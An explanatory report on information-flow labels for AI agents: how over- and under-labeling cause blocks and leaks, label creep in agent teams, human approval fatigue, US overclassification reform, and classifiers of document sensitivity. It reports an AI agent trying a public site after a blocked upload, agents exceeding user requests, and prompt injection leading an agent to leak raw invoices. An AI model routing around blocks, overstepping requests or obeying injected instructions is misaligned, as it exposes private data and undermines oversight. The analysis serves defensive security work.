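If 10% of harmless documents are mislabeled, the software blocks more than half of harmless emails once the agent reads seven documents. If the company wants to block at most one in ten harmless emails that draw on twenty documents, it can mislabel only about one harmless document in 190.

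Only documents whose labels reach the email count toward *k*. FIDES can lower *k* by keeping a file in a variable that the planning model never opens. *k* rises when an agent reads everything its search returns, even if the first file already contained the answer.

The government audits measured the share of classified documents that should not have been classified. That figure doesn't give *q* directly, because *q* is the share of harmless documents that are labeled Secret. Suppose one office has 1,000 documents and marks 100 of them Secret, ten of them needlessly. An audit would find that 10% of its Secret documents are overclassified. The office has 910 harmless documents, so *q* is only about 1%, and an agent that reads five of them is blocked about 5% of the time. A second office marks 900 of its 1,000 documents Secret, 90 of them needlessly. An audit would again find 10%, but this office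 has only 190 harmless documents, so *q* is 47%, and an agent that reads five of them is blocked 96% of the time.

Default labels can raise *q* even higher. In the earlier example of a company whose default was Confidential, 600 of the 900 harmless files kept that label. An agent that read two harmless files there would be blocked 89% of the time.

### When a secret document is marked Public

Now suppose a customer asks for a project summary, and the agent reads ten documents to write it. Nine are harmless and one is secret. The secret one has a chance *u* of carrying a Public label by mistake. The email leaks the secret only if that label is wrong and none of the nine harmless documents has a Secret label. With independent errors, the probability is

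*u*(1 − *q*)⁹.

If *u* is 5% and *q* is 10%, the probability of a leak is about 1.9%. If the company corrected every over-labeled document and changed nothing else, *q* would fall to zero and the probability would rise to 5%. In 1,000 such emails, the expected number of leaks would increase from about 19 to 50.

Over-labeling can hide under-labeling. Suppose an email is blocked because of a delivery memo needlessly labeled Secret. The log gives the memo as the reason, so an investigator will correct its label and have no cause to check the salary file beside it, which is wrongly labeled Public. A company that starts by removing needless labels, because employees complain about those, may see its first leaks soon afterward. The salary file was already mislabeled, but the memo's Secret label had been preventing the leak by accident.

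This accidental protection is unreliable. If the agent reads only the secret document, the probability of a leak is still 5%, however many other files the company has over-labeled. Reading a second secret document gives better protection, because one correct Secret label is enough to stop the email. Both documents would be mislabeled Public only 0.25% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

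### Errors that affect a whole folder

Labeling errors are often correlated. A template, a default setting or a vague classification guide can give every document in a folder the same wrong label.

In the extreme case, 10% of folders have a Secret label on every document and the rest have no over-labeled documents. Each harmless document still has a 10% chance of carrying a Secret label. But an agent that reads ten harmless documents from one folder is blocked only 10% of the time, because the labels on those ten documents are either all right or all wrong. If the errors were independent, it would be blocked 65% of the time.

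Leaks become more likely when one mistake affects several labels. Suppose one mistake determines the labels of all nine harmless documents, but the secret document's error is separate. The secret document has a 5% chance of being marked Public, and the harmless documents have a 90% chance of not blocking the email, so the probability of a leak is 5% × 90%, or 4.5%. If the secret document is marked Public because its folder has a low default, the harmless documents beside it are Public too, and nothing blocks the email. The probability of a leak is then 5%. A second secret document in that folder would also be marked Public, so it wouldn't block the email either.

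| Situation | Independent errors | Errors shared by a folder |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmless documents: email blocked | 65% | 10% |
| One secret and nine harmless documents: leak | 1.9% | 4.5% to 5% |
| Two secret documents and no others: leak | 0.25% | up to 5% |

Real companies probably fall between the two columns, because careless slips are roughly independent but errors from default labels are correlated. How an agent searches also affects how often it is blocked. An agent that takes one document from each of ten folders is blocked 65% of the time, even when errors are shared within each folder.

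Shared errors also concentrate the harm. Independent errors would block some of every team's emails, but a team whose folder has the wrong default label can send nothing from it, while another team notices no problem. A company that tries out an agent on one team's files could easily conclude that over-labeling is harmless or that it makes the agent unusable.

### Label creep in teams of agents

Label creep happens when software joins labels and never lowers them, so restrictive labels spread to more and more data. It can make an agent less useful even if every source label is correct. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents, without a language model, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

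Their simulator generated more than 9,000 abstract tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. It divided the calls among several agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or passed on sensitive information, stayed in a sensitive state for the rest of the task. The researchers measured utility loss as the share of tool calls that brought in sensitive information or took place in that state. They compared each network of agents with an ideal one that directly linked all pairs of agents that needed to exchange results, and no others.

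Networks with more direct links lost less utility. In a sparse network, a message has to pass through other agents, and each of them picks up its label. If a payroll agent sends a figure to a report-writing agent through a coordinator, the coordinator is then labelled sensitive, and so is anything it later sends to the calendar agent. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, utility loss was about five percentage points above the ideal in a network that routed everything through one central agent, and about three points above it in a ring. A network that linked every agent to every other matched the ideal.

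Across nine networks, those with higher density, the share of possible links that exist, generally lost less utility. The rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. The sample is small, but the mechanism makes the result plausible.

Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent then saw less. But it added links to monitor: a fully connected team of five agents has 10 links, and one of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also lowered the loss in every network, although the imperfect networks then fell further behind the ideal. For example, a company could let one banking agent handle all financial records.

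Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent label creep, because substantial loss remained even in the ideal network. They also want safe ways to lower labels. The conclusion follows from their model, which has no declassification, but their measure overstates the practical damage. It counts a payroll agent's access to salaries as a loss, even though the agent needs them to pay people and no policy would stop it. A real policy would block only some of the calls an agent makes in a sensitive state.

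The simulation doesn't vary label accuracy. The simulator determines which calls are sensitive, so its labels are correct by definition. Over-labeling would have the same effect as adding sensitive calls. If four of 20 calls are sensitive and each of the other 16 has a 10% chance of a needless label, restrictive labels would come from an average of 5.6 calls instead of four. The utility loss would be higher in every network.

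Unnecessary labels also build up within a single model call when the output inherits labels from inputs it didn't use. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined recorded model calls based on code from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, and found that between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. The paper's tool, like RTBAS, uses the model's attention to find and drop the labels from such inputs. On 120 steps recorded from an agent under attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and wrongly dropped 3.9% of the necessary ones.

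A tool that drops the labels of documents that didn't affect an agent's output does little to prevent blocks caused by wrong source labels. Suppose an agent reads 20 harmless documents before writing an email, 13% of them don't affect the email, and the tool drops the labels of half of those. The email then carries the labels of about 18.7 documents instead of 20. If 10% of harmless documents are over-labeled, the chance that the email is blocked falls only from 88% to 86%.

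### How blocked actions become requests for approval

An agent can't remove a block by reading more. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) proved this in *APPA* for their own flow-control system. To release the data anyway, the agent needs an authorized exception for that particular call, or a trusted tool that changes the data, for example by deleting the secret parts. An approved tool can also supply a missing label. The exception can come from a set of fixed rules, a second model or a person.

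In practice, a person often decides whether a blocked action should go ahead. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier tests treated every blocked action as a failed task, when a real system would ask the user. They therefore measured the total number of approvals an agent needs in the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes without any.

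The researchers tested four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks before every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. The others ask only when an action would break the flow-control policy. Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, builds on FIDES and also informs the planning model of the labels and policies so that the model can choose a plan that avoids violations. The model must also justify opening a hidden file before it does so. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3-mini as the planning model.

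| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). Both models date from 2025, and the exact counts would differ with newer ones. The comparison still shows that flow control can reduce how many questions people have to answer, compared with asking them about everything.

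Part of Prudentia's advantage doesn't extend to over-labeled documents. If an untrusted email contains a list of ten jobs, the agent can ask the user once to vouch for the email and then do all ten. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar one-time approval for lowering a document's confidentiality label. They reasoned that whether private information may be released depends on the situation, so the agent should ask each time. That is sensible for a real secret, but if a harmless delivery memo is marked Confidential, the sales manager will have to approve its release again for every customer who asks about delivery.

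The approval counts are also based on the assumptions that the data is labeled appropriately and that the user approves every request in a successful task. Most of the requests concern untrusted data, because the policy lets an agent that has read only trusted material send information to anyone. A policy that always checked secrecy would produce more requests, and over-labeling would add to them. If an agent sends 100 harmless emails a day, each based on ten documents, and 10% of harmless documents are labeled Secret, its user would receive about 65 requests a day, all of which should be approved.

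### Do people read the requests?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 emails to people who may not see secrets. Of these, 980 each draw on ten harmless documents, and 20 each draw on one secret document and nine harmless ones. With the earlier error rates of 10% and 5%, the software blocks about 638 of the harmless emails and nearly all of the 20 that contain a secret. A reviewer who judged every blocked email correctly would also approve 97% of them.

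Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. It had 1,053 paid professional testers use a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers were also working on a practice project, where a mistake could not hurt them. Even so, the decline during a session is strong evidence that repetition makes people less careful.

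Software professionals describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 107 of them about permission requests for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers suspect the last figure is too low.

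Fatigue isn't the only cause, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these. Another group first wrote rules for when the agent could act, had to ask or must never act. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Four-fifths of their rules required the agent to ask, so participants had mostly postponed their decisions. The number of requests alone doesn't easily explain the higher approval rate, though the comparison is less certain because Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random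 assignment.

People also approve too much because the request leaves out what they need to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a problem close to that of a blocked email. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and it then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but sending the report is forbidden because its contents came from the raw invoices.

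Eighty unpaid volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 33%. When the prompt also stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, they approved 24%. This last improvement is uncertain, since the data are also consistent with no difference between that prompt and the one with the log. However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the best prompt instead of 16, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%.

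At 33 seconds each, the 65 needless requests a day in the earlier example would take reviewers about 36 minutes. Reviewers would probably also do worse than the volunteers, because only 3% of the requests in the example of 1,000 emails involve a secret, while the volunteers saw an unsafe request half of the time.

Approval errors can matter far more than labeling errors. With a firm block, 1.9% of the emails that drew on one secret and nine harmless documents leaked the secret. If a person instead reviewed each blocked email and approved 24% of them, the lowest rate in the study by Hossain and colleagues, about 26% of the emails would leak. At the 55% approval rate for an ordinary prompt, about 56% would. These approval rates come from invented scenarios and may not carry over to a real office, but they would have to be far lower for wrong labels to be the main source of leaks.

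A reviewer's approval can also undo the accidental protection that over-labeling provides. When the salary file is marked Public and the delivery memo Secret, the approval request lists only the memo as the reason for the block. A careful reviewer opens the memo, sees that it is harmless and approves the email, which also contains the salaries. If every reviewer did this, the probability of a leak from an under-labeled document would rise from 1.9% back to 5%.

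### When is a block safer than a leak?

A defender of strict labels can reply that a needless block wastes some time, while a leak may be impossible to undo. This is often right for a single doubtful email. The argument also supports using flow control even when many labels are wrong. In the example of 1,000 emails, the software stops almost all of the 20 that contain a secret, but it also needlessly blocks 638 others. If those blocks are final, the software prevents more harm than it causes whenever a leak is more than about 33 times as harmful as a needless block. Leaking an informant's name or the terms of an unannounced merger would easily do that much harm.

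The reply is a much weaker defense of over-labeling itself. Without any over-labeled documents, the software would still stop 19 of the 20 emails, with no needless blocks. The over-labels prevent an average of 0.6 further leaks and cause all 638 needless blocks, so they are worth keeping only if a leak does at least about 1,000 times as much harm as a needless block. A company with secrets that valuable would do better to look for secrets mislabeled as Public.

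Blocking an agent because of a wrong label can cause serious harm. Suppose a pump manufacturer's agent tries to warn customers that a valve may fail, but a control blocks the warning because the test report the agent read was labeled Confidential by default. If nobody reviews the block until Monday, someone could be injured in the meantime. Similar harm can occur in government when a wrong label stops an analyst from sharing a warning with another agency.

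Flow control is also safe only if it covers the other tools an agent may try when one is blocked. At Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. The upload failed for technical reasons rather than because of a label, but a blocked email gives an agent the same reason to try a different tool.

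Users also look for ways around the controls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. The reports don't show how common this is, since people report only the cases that go wrong, but in Anthropic's usage data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Wang and colleagues add that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that no production system they examined has a principled way to narrow it again.

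In the example, over-labeling causes more leaks than it prevents if needless blocks lead more than about 3% of users to switch the check off. With the check on, an average of 0.4 emails in 1,000 leak a secret when the labels are too strict, compared with 1 when nobody over-labels. The number rises to 20 when the check is off.

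## Can people repair the labels?

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 let US agencies pay cash awards to employees who classify documents accurately. In their 2013 and 2016 reviews, inspectors general found no case of an agency paying one and reported no penalties for bad classification decisions, according to CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019). Many other remedies for wrong labels are also set out in a rule or a detailed plan, but there is little evidence on whether they make labels more accurate.

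### Estimating the error rate from a sample

An organization can estimate how many of its labels are wrong without reading every file. Suppose a company has 10,000 files marked Confidential and 90,000 marked Public. It draws 200 of the Confidential files at random, and a reviewer finds that 40 of them should have been Public. The estimated rate of over-labeling is 40/200, or 20%. For an estimated rate *p* and a sample of *n* files, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

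1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/200) ≈ 0.055.

The true rate is therefore probably between 14.5% and 25.5%. At ten minutes a file, the review takes about 33 hours.

The company also needs a sample of its Public files, because the first sample can't reveal labels that are too low. Suppose the reviewer checks 200 Public files and finds two that should be Confidential. At that 1% rate, 900 of the 90,000 Public files would be mislabeled, and about one in ten of the company's roughly 8,900 sensitive files would be unprotected. This estimate is very rough because the sample contains only two errors. The true share of sensitive files that are unprotected could be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 30%. A company that worries mainly about leaks should spend most of its reviewing time on Public files.

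These margins account only for chance in which files were sampled and assume that the reviewer is always right. Suppose a second reviewer checks the same 200 Confidential files, agrees about 30 of the 40 errors and objects to 15 other labels. Both reviewers object to 15% of the labels, and at least one of them objects to 27.5%. A sample of 2,000 files would cut the margin of error to less than two percentage points, but it would not make the reviewers agree more often. GAO's auditors faced similar disagreement when they questioned 26% of documents and officials conceded 5%.

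Reviewers can also be wrong because they know too little about the subject. Inspectors at the Environmental Protection Agency thought parts of a scientific report were overclassified, because the report itself cast doubt on whether releasing some of its data would threaten national security. The agency's security office then explained the threat, and the inspectors accepted the explanation. A second reviewer is still useful, because the files the two reviewers disagree on show which definitions need rewriting.

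US agencies already have to inspect samples of their own classified documents, but CIGIE found that some samples were not representative. In 2016 the Energy Department's central security office had done only 37% of the yearly reviews of classification decisions that its policy required.

### Written reasons, penalties and rewards

Goitein and Shapiro proposed in 2011 that officials fill in a short electronic form whenever they classify a document. An original classifier would describe the damage that disclosure could cause and certify that the purpose was not to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. A derivative classifier who relied on a guide would cite the exact paragraph and explain why it applied. Someone who copied a mark from another document would only have to list the sources. An auditor could then check the stated reason instead of guessing it.

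The White House's *Highlights of Exec Order on Classified Information* (1995) lists a duty to give reasons for classification among the features of President Clinton's order, along with sanctions for overclassification. In practice, officials could meet this duty with a short code. Fuller reasons would take more time. A form that took one minute for each of the 55 million derivative decisions of fiscal year 2016 would occupy about 500 full-time employees. Goitein and Shapiro see some benefit in the delay, since it might discourage officials from classifying a document only because they see no reason not to. But officials could paste the same sentence into every form, so someone would have to read a sample of them.

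Under the same plan, inspectors general would audit 20 to 30 documents from each classifier they selected. Repeated bad results would bring escalating consequences for the classifier, the managers and the agency. Such small samples can reliably identify only the worst offenders. If inspectors took action when at least five of 25 documents were overclassified, an official who overclassifies 10% of the time would reach that number by chance in about one audit in ten, and one who overclassifies 30% of the time would escape in about one in eleven. The plan lets auditors read more documents when the first sample raises concerns, which would reduce unfair penalties.

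Penalties could counteract the incentive to mark too much. In the earlier model, a labeler who feels only a tenth of the harm of needless secrecy marks any document with more than a 1.1% chance of being sensitive. If auditors check 5% of her documents and impose a penalty of 10 for each needless mark, her expected penalty for a needless mark is 0.5. This raises the total harm she expects from a needless mark from 0.1 to 0.6, and her threshold rises to 0.6/9.6, or about 6%. A penalty of 50 would raise it to about 22%, well above the 10% threshold that counts both harms in full, so she would leave open some documents that she ought to protect.

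Goitein and Shapiro would also protect derivative classifiers from punishment for leaving ambiguous information unmarked. Fear of such punishment seems to be common. At a public meeting in January 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, recalled being told to overclassify when in doubt, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. "You never want to be the gal who underclassifies," she said.

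### Challenges from readers

A reader with access to a classified document can challenge its label in writing. An original classifier responsible for the information has 60 days to answer, and the reader can appeal to the interagency panel. The Pentagon made this process better known after its first review under the 2010 Act. The share of its classification guides that explained how to challenge a label rose from 37.5% in 2013 to 94% in 2016 (103 of the 109 that inspectors reviewed).

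In the 2016 review, inspectors surveyed 1,988 Pentagon classifiers. Of these, 83% knew that the department encouraged challenges to classification decisions, but only 135, or about 7%, had made one, even counting informal questions. That seems low, given that more than 60% of the derivative classifiers questioned in 2013 had seen similar information classified at different levels. Goitein and Shapiro propose allowing anonymous challenges and paying small awards for successful ones.

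Challenges could save a company time if its agents keep running into the same wrong label. In the earlier example, the sales manager had to approve every email that drew on the harmless delivery memo. If each approval takes 33 seconds and a challenge takes ten minutes, the challenge saves more time than it takes after 19 emails. It also helps every other employee whose agent reads the memo. But readers notice only the labels that get in their way, so challenges will correct far more labels that are too high than too low.

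### Fewer levels, smaller units and expiry dates

A company can also redesign its labels so that people have fewer chances to get them wrong. Suppose two employees label 1,000 files and disagree about 100. They split between Public and Internal on 60 of those files, and between Internal and Confidential on the other 40. Merging Internal with Confidential would remove the 40 disagreements, but it would put every Internal file under the stricter rules. If contractors may see only Public and Internal files, an agent could no longer send them the holiday schedule. The reviews under the 2010 Act did not test this remedy, because Obama's order sets the same three levels for every agency.

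Labeling each paragraph separately would stop harmless text from inheriting the label of a sensitive passage nearby, but this helps an agent only if its tools can fetch a single paragraph with its own label. Paragraph labels also take more work and can expose secrets. If an employee wrongly marks a sensitive paragraph Public, an agent can send it out, whereas a Confidential label on the whole file would have prevented that.

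Even a label for a single paragraph can be too broad. Inspectors at the Transportation Department noticed that writers combined information from different classification levels in one paragraph, which they then correctly marked at the highest level. Someone who later copied a harmless sentence from that paragraph might mark it at the same high level. The inspectors found no case of this happening.

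Expiry dates lower labels without anyone rereading the document, but only if software can read the dates. Goitein and Shapiro propose storing the date in the file's metadata, along with the sources and the guide paragraph that justified the mark. If an agency later withdrew that paragraph, software could find every document that relied on it. In the earlier radar station example, software could trace the needless 2020 mark to the budget summary and the briefing slides. It could remove the summary's mark if nothing else in it was secret, and move the slides' expiry date from 2045 to 2030, because their other four sources stay Secret until then. This would require accurate source lists, which the Justice auditors rarely found.

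The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Recommendations and Reports* lists a 2011 paper on a similar idea, "self-declassifying documents", by Ann Levin of the contractor CACI. An expiry date can still release a secret too early, for example if a convoy leaves a week late. Software could reduce this risk by warning the file's owner shortly before the label expires.

### Did the 2010 Act reduce secrecy?

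The follow-up reviews of 2016 give little evidence that the Act reduced overclassification, partly because nine of the 13 inspectors general did not address the subject that year. At the Transportation Department, inspectors found overclassification in about 7.5% of cases in one division and 3.5% in another. At the Energy Department, 65% of 231 documents and emails had marking errors in the first review and 66% of 232 did in the follow-up, though the two reviews may not have counted errors in the same way.

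The number of Justice Department officials who could make original classification decisions fell from 64 in fiscal year 2013 to 46 in 2016, according to the *Follow-up Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation* (2016) by the department's Office of the Inspector General. The number of original classification decisions fell from 4,455 in fiscal year 2013 to zero in fiscal year 2015.

| Part of the department | Original decisions, 2013 | Original decisions, 2015 | Derivative decisions, 2013 | Derivative decisions, 2015 |
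|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 11 | 0 | 8,694,400 | 7,683,400 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 950 | 0 | 77,365 | 62,801 |
| National Security Division | 3,494 | 0 | 1,722 | 5,784 |
| Whole department | 4,455 | 0 | 8,774,702 | 7,752,878 |

The fall to zero mostly reflects a change in how officials recorded their decisions. In 2013 the auditors had found that staff in several divisions recorded decisions as original when someone had already classified the information, which made the decisions derivative. The department then trained staff to tell the two kinds apart. At the National Security Division, original decisions fell to zero while derivative ones more than tripled, and the total rose from 5,216 to 5,784.

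Derivative decisions across the department fell by about a million. The FBI accounted for 99% of that drop, and its officials could not identify a specific reason. The Drug Enforcement Administration made about 20% fewer original and derivative decisions combined, so relabeling alone can't explain its figures. But a lower count doesn't show that a smaller share of the labels was wrong.

The change may still have made labels more consistent. Two officials who look up the same fact in a guide should choose the same level, but they can choose different levels if each makes an original decision.

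Auditors criticized the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2013 for overusing ORCON, a mark that forbids recipients to pass a document on without the originator's permission. Officials kept using it because they thought it was the only way to stop other agencies from acting on their information without consulting them first. The agency's intelligence office did not end its broad use of ORCON until January 2016, after settling on an existing mark, "DEA Sensitive", that met the same need. Auditors who want to remove a label should find out what its users are trying to achieve with it.

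### Reviewing the guides

Correcting one entry in a classification guide can prevent thousands of wrong labels. Obama's order requires agencies to review their guides periodically, but the reviews are easy to postpone. The Justice Department planned to finish examining its guides by June 2015, missed that date, and in January 2016 suspended the work to combine it with a government-wide review due in mid-2017. The department's security staff believed the Criminal Division had retired one guide in 2014, but the division's officials were still using it two years later.

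The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyzes satellite images, went further and merged 65 guides into one that staff can search online. According to the National Archives' *PIDB Executive Session held on October 16, 2024* (2024), this removed conflicting instructions and allows more accurate decisions. The first benefit is plausible, but the announcement gives no error rates from before and after the merger to support the second. A single guide also means that one overcautious entry now affects everyone who uses it.

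### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, President Trump gave agency heads 45 days to identify policies that cause their agencies to classify more information than necessary, ExecutiveGov reported. His administration's management agenda also includes reducing overclassification.

Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, wants Congress to take over much of the rule-making from the president. An interagency task force would define "damage to the national security", which agencies now interpret differently. Senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify would pay financial penalties, and employees who successfully challenged classification decisions would receive awards. Agencies would also have to publish yearly audits with standardized counts of these decisions. The last government-wide figures, for fiscal year 2017, were 58,501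 original and 49 million derivative decisions.

Harper would also require agencies to spend an amount equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification. Bill Burr and Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a private research group, proposed such a "classification tax" to the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2011. The money could shorten the review backlog, but it would not stop officials from overclassifying new documents. Penalties for leaders might, but the audits would have to be independent, because leaders could otherwise avoid penalties by choosing lenient auditors.

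The Public Interest Declassification Board concentrates more on administration. Its 2025 report calls for common standards, a central system for managing classified records, and stable funding for the Board's own work. The Board's *Congressional Interest Reinforces the Need for Systematic Declassification Reform* also calls for central oversight, because agencies apply different standards when deciding what must stay secret. The Board can advise but can't order a release. It wrote to the president in June, and by November 2026 the government had published September 11 records that the Board had long sought, though few records get that kind of attention.

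CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a 2026 proposal to let the defense secretary withhold controlled unclassified information (CUI) from people who request it. If Congress approved the proposal, a needless CUI mark would do more harm than it does now.

The main objection to faster release is that some old records still contain real secrets. When the government opened more than 8.5 million pages on Nazi and Japanese war crimes, it held back records that could identify confidential sources, damage foreign relations or help adversaries build weapons of mass destruction. The objection applies most directly to Harper's proposal to let the National Archives declassify other agencies' old records in its custody without referring them back to those agencies. The 2006 archives audit found that some reviewers had released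 sensitive records because they did not recognize information that another agency needed to check.

The Archives could measure this risk before Congress gives it the power. Its staff could review a random sample of old records, and the agencies that created the records could then review them independently. Because those agencies tend to be cautious, the interagency appeals panel would have to settle the disagreements.

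## Can a model tell how sensitive a document's content is?

A model can check a document for a diagnosis, a password or an account of secret negotiations, regardless of how the document is labeled. That could help when people have left the label out or chosen the wrong one. A model must recognize a diagnosis before it can judge who may receive it, but recognition alone isn't enough, since the patient's doctor may see the diagnosis and her employer may not.

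### From word lists to trained classifiers

Pattern-matching rules miss secrets that have no fixed wording. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) describes a classifier that Graham McDonald and colleagues built in 2014, which learned from examples instead. The classifier predicted whether a British government document fell under the exemptions for international relations or personal information in the UK's freedom of information law. Later versions also took account of grammar and the meanings of words.

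*SARA* (2024) notes that this line of work used a single collection of 3,801 real government documents. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) reports that 502 of them (13.2%) were sensitive. A program that labeled every document harmless would therefore be right 86.8% of the time but find no sensitive documents, so researchers also report recall, the share of sensitive documents that a classifier finds, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are sensitive.

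Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, trained a combination of seven algorithms on nearly a million US State Department cables from the 1970s. The algorithms used only information available before a cable was sent, such as its text, subject, sender and recipient. They found 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives, but could not reliably pick out cables marked "Limited Official Use", a category that had no clear definition at the time.

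Some sensitive cables also looked harmless. A travel reservation may be secret only because the traveler is on a sensitive mission, which the text doesn't mention. A better classifier would not solve this problem without information from outside the document.

A classifier can also score well by relying on classification marks in the text. Many cables have "(C)" for Confidential or "(S)" for Secret at the start of each paragraph. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, tested this on US cables that WikiLeaks had published. A simple classifier was 99.0% accurate on the raw text, but only 86.3% accurate on a set of 16,000 cables with the marks removed. BERT, an early language model trained for the task, reached 89.1% on the cleaned set and still missed about 13% of the sensitive cables.

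The lower figures are the relevant ones for a company that wants to label unmarked files, but even they may not apply to other archives. Souza and colleagues note that the WikiLeaks cables were 5% to 6% of those the department produced between 2005 and 2010, and probably not a random sample, since they mention the Wrangel Islands more often than Russia.

### Tests of language models in 2026

Larooij and Graus tested whether a small language model, Qwen3.5 9B, could recognize material covered by the deliberative process privilege. The privilege lets US agencies withhold advice and opinions written before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. The model runs on an ordinary graphics card, so an agency would not have to send unreviewed documents to an outside company.

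The test used 4,502 sentences, 1,291 of them deliberative, from the papers of two officials in the Clinton White House. The best version of the model reasoned in steps and saw five examples of sentences it had earlier misjudged. It had a recall of 80% and a precision of 54%, meaning it found about 1,030 of the deliberative sentences, missed about 260 and wrongly flagged about 870 others. In earlier work on the same material, a trained BERT classifier had a recall of 71% and a precision of 73%.

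Having more copies of the model review its answers made the results worse. Recall fell from 80% to 46%, largely because the reviewing copies overturned many correct flags.

Expert annotators supplied the correct answers, judging each sentence without seeing the rest of the document. That made the task more manageable but less realistic. The privilege covers only material from before a decision, and a single sentence often doesn't show whether it came before or after one. For example, "We should expand the program" could come from a proposal or from a speech defending a settled policy.

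The papers are real, but the model's precision also depends on what share of the sentences are deliberative. The researchers left out one batch in which only 8% were, compared with 29% in the rest. If the model made errors at the same rates in a batch like that, its precision would fall to about 20%, meaning that about four in five flags would be wrong.

Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested a larger model that sorts whole documents into seven categories, six for sensitive or harmful content and one for safe documents. Dobrovolskyi trained the model on 78,358 examples, more than half of them written by GPT-4, and compared it with 48 pattern rules on 1,000 new documents. The table gives the percentage of documents that each method put in the right category.

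| Category | Pattern rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and other credentials | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| Personal information | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| Financial | 48.0 | 100.0 |
| Medical | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| Confidential | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Malicious | 38.0 | 95.3 |
| Safe | 87.2 | 98.0 |
| All documents | 52.7 | 95.0 |

Despite its low medical score, the model didn't classify any medical document as safe. It put 22 of the 32 misclassified ones under personal information and the other ten under confidential. If a company gives all three categories the same label, these mistakes don't change the label a document gets. They matter if only the company doctor may open medical files while the whole personnel department may open personal ones.

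For an AI agent, errors on safe documents matter more. The trained model wrongly flagged 2% of them, and the pattern rules wrongly flagged 12.8%. If the errors were independent and a single flag stopped an agent from sending email, an agent that had read ten harmless documents would be blocked 18% of the time with the model and 75% with the rules. In practice the errors are probably correlated, because a model that wrongly flags one delivery memo is likely to flag the next.

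General-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 75% and 80% overall and wrongly flagged 22% to 63% of the safe documents. These models date from 2025 and had only a prompt to explain the categories, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do with good instructions.

Dobrovolskyi created both the training data and the 1,000 test documents, all synthetic. A model can do well on the test partly because these documents resemble its training data. The scheme also lists Top Secret markings as an example of confidential content, so the perfect score in that category may partly reflect the problem Zainab and colleagues found in the cables.

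Another test, on 500 items from public collections such as Enron emails and medical transcripts, gave 93.8%. This is better evidence, but the test included no financial documents, confidential documents or credential files, because no suitable public collections exist. The evidence is therefore weakest for the documents that most resemble government secrets.

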